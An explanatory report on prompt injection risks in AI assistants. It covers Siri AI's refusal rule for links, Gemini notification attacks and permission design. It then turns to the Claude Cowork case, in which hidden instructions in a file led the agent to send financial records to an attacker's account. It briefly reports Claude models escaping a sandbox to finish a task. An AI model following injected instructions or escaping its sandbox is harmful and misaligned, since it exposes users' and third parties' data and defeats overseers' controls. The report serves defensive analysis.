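Apple restricted Siri AI during the beta. *Apple tells Siri AI to clearly refuse requests to summarize URLs* (Mendes, 2026) describes a rule that Apple added to the system prompt in June. When a user asks for a summary of a link, Siri AI should say that it can't access web pages and should not suggest a workaround.

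Apple gave no reason for the rule. According to IT之家's *苹果iOS 27 Beta 2收紧Siri AI* (2026), Mendes's outlet, 9to5Mac, guessed that Apple wanted to protect publishers from losing visitors. In *Siri AI*, Schwarzenbach (2026) saw the rule as a way to protect other companies' intellectual property.

The rule may improve security even if Apple had other motives, because an assistant that never opens a page can't follow instructions on it. How much it helps depends on whether Siri AI has no tool for opening links or has one that its system prompt forbids it to use. An engineer could check this with a direct tool call. Users lose fairly little, since Apple Intelligence can still summarise a page they have already opened in Safari, but this feature also means that text from a hostile page can still reach one of Apple's models.

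In October, Apple's iOS 27.2 let users choose apps that Siri AI may not read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had campaigned for such a setting, welcomed it in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026). EFF was concerned about privacy, because AI features that rely on cloud processing could send the contents of encrypted messages off the phone without the user's knowledge.

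Excluding a messaging app from Siri AI should also help against injection, because the app no longer supplies strangers' text that Siri AI might obey or private messages it might leak. However, *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026) explains that users who exclude Apple's Messages app can no longer ask Siri AI to read messages aloud or answer them.

The same update gave Siri AI access to more data, including voicemail, the names of calendar event attendees, photos attached to messages and Safari browsing history. It also let Siri AI remember past conversations. Anyone with the user's phone number can leave a voicemail. Someone who installed the update and never opened the new setting may therefore have become easier to attack, even though Apple had added a protection.

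EFF also looked at Google's assistant on Android. Users choose which apps to connect to Gemini, but a separate permission, Device Assistance, lets it read notifications. Users need that permission for basic functions such as setting a timer, and EFF suspects most people have turned it on. SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini came through notifications, so a user who only wanted a timer may also be exposed to such attacks. Google could reduce the risk by splitting the permission in two.

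David C recommends a much stricter rule for permissions, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so the summariser shouldn't be able to either once it has read the stranger's email. This would prevent the theft of a mailbox whatever the email contained. It would also prevent the feature from replying to the email, and replying is the main reason to let it send mail.

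As a compromise, OpenAI's Atlas browser offers a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, according to Fortune (2025). In this mode, a hijacked agent can't search the user's mailbox, but it also can't help with anything that requires signing in.

### Confirmations and default settings

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were presumably legitimate, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as they received more of them.

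The company responded by running Claude Code in a sandbox, where it could change files in the current project but had no network access by default. Because fewer actions could do harm, permission requests fell by 84%. With fewer requests to answer, users would be more likely to read each one.

Requiring approval for risky actions works only if the actions that skip approval are harmless. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which is separate from Anthropic's similarly named product, could email its own user without asking for approval. Although only the user received the email, it could contain an external image that leaked data when the user opened the message (Willison, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

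Default settings determine how many people face the risk without choosing it. Microsoft left its experimental Windows agents off by default, but the security researcher Dormann (2026) reported the day after iOS 27 came out that Apple had made "Siri AI (Beta)" the default version of Siri. He also found that upgrading turned Apple Intelligence features back on for people who had disabled them. A beta label means much less when people get the beta by installing a routine update.

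### Claude Cowork and a leak reported earlier

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, as a research preview for Max subscribers with Macs. Cowork can read, edit and create files in a folder the user selects. Anthropic warned users about prompt injection and advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork, limit it to trusted sites and watch for suspicious actions, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026).

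Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a file from the internet with hidden instructions. Cowork then sent a loan estimate, with financial figures and parts of social security numbers, to an attacker's account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a different scenario, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5, which is more resistant to injection, to leak customer records the same way.

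The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, but later told him that such leaks were in scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic first advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Eighty-one days after Rehberger's report, PromptArmor showed that the new product had the same weakness.

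So Anthropic had received a warning about this way out before it released Cowork. It may have judged the risk acceptable for a preview, or the Cowork team may not have connected the report to its own product. The public accounts don't show which. Either way, closing the report as a model problem misclassified it, because much of the fault was in the software around the model.

Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the rest of the user's system. A filter limited which internet addresses it could contact, but had to allow Anthropic's own service. The filter checked the destination but not whose account would receive the data. Anthropic writes that the files got out even though the virtual machine worked as designed, and that the filter, which Anthropic had built itself, failed.

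Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine by 16 January. The repaired filter accepts a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the credential issued for that Cowork session, so data can no longer go to a stranger's account by this route. Hidden instructions in a file may still influence Claude, which could still damage files in the folder.

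### Can a warning make the risk acceptable?

Users differ in how much they have to lose, and they usually know more about that than the company does. Someone who gives Cowork a folder of recipes risks little and may save hours of work. Holding the product back until it is safe enough for people with confidential records would deny it to that user for little benefit. Anthropic also let people choose the folder, which gave them some control in addition to the warning.

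PromptArmor objects that Anthropic told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork but also encouraged them to use it to organise their desktops, where many people keep such files. It also agrees with Willison that it is unfair to ask people who don't program to spot signs of prompt injection. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the injected instructions were practically invisible in the document. When Cowork launched, The Decoder argued that IT administrators should decide what it can access, because many individual users have never heard of prompt injection.

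Anthropic has since accepted part of this criticism. Its engineers write that a non-technical office worker shouldn't have to judge the commands an agent wants to run. Specialists at an AI company can miss an attack too. In an authorised exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, and the employee gave Claude Code the instructions it contained. When Anthropic reran those instructions 25 times, Claude sent out stored credentials 24 times. The exercise involved only one employee, so it doesn't show how often people fall for such messages.

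A warning is most useful when the reader can act on it before anything goes wrong. Users can follow "Don't connect a folder with financial documents" in advance, but "watch for suspicious actions" requires them to recognise an attack in progress. Even the first warning does nothing for other people whose data is in the folder, such as the borrower named in a loan estimate, who never saw Anthropic's advice or chose to take part in the preview.

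Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero" and makes users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. That may be reasonable for a careless request, but it is harder to defend for an attack the user had no realistic way to see. A developer who can't keep sensitive data out of a feature, such as an email summariser, should rely on limits in the software and use warnings only to explain those limits.

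### How long do fixes take?

A company can repair a flaw only after someone notices it. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may show up in the log. Anthropic points out that a successful theft can appear there as a normal, authorised action. A company may therefore overlook a successful attack even if it noticed the failed attempts before it.

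The published dates allow only a rough comparison of what happens after a report.

| Flaw | Where the company made the fix | Reported | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, notifications | Google's servers | By 17 August 2025 | About 3 months or longer, to Google's confirmation |
| Siri AI, false consent | Users' devices | 31 July 2026 | Under 45 days |
| Apple's on-device model | Users' devices | 15 October 2025 | Until iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 |
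| Claude Cowork, file leak | Virtual machine on users' computers | 25 October 2025, for the chat product | Between 83 and 217 days |

The range for Cowork is wide because Anthropic was still updating the virtual machine on 16 January, and the first clear description of the finished repair is in the engineering account that Willison (2026) discussed on 30 May. The time is measured from Rehberger's report on the chat product, because Cowork didn't exist yet.

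Four cases are too few to show whether companies repair servers faster than devices, but in these cases the quickest fix with a known limit was on devices. The clearer difference is that devices stay exposed after a fix is released until their users install it. Suppose the summariser runs on 100,000 computers and half of the remaining users install the fix each week. After four weeks, 6,250 computers would still be exposed.

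Companies can't always fix a flaw on the server. Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software, and a request's source could be identified only inside the virtual machine. Anthropic has since moved new Cowork tasks for individual subscribers to its own cloud, which should make similar repairs easier to deliver, but its servers now process the local files that Claude opens.

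### Why a fix needs retesting when the model changes

OpenAI responded to the attacks on Atlas partly by training a new version of the agent's model to resist them. Because that part of the fix exists only in the trained model, OpenAI would have to train any replacement model against the same attacks and check that the training had worked. A developer who pays to use another company's model may not control when that model changes.

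A rule in the system prompt depends just as much on the model. If only the prompt enforces Siri AI's refusal to open links, that refusal could become more or less reliable with each new version. Cowork's repaired filter rejects a stranger's credential whichever model sends the request. This kind of fix is valuable because PromptArmor found that switching from Haiku to the more resistant Opus 4.5 did not close the attack route.

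But a new model can also get around a barrier that held against the old one. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. It warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The retest therefore needs an open-ended search for new routes as well as a check that the old one is still closed.

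The same applies when a connected service changes. Anthropic notes that a tool hosted by another company can change at any time after a user approves it. If the summariser's calendar service began returning the full text of invitations instead of only their titles, strangers could use that text to send instructions to the model, even though the developer had not changed the model or the feature's code.
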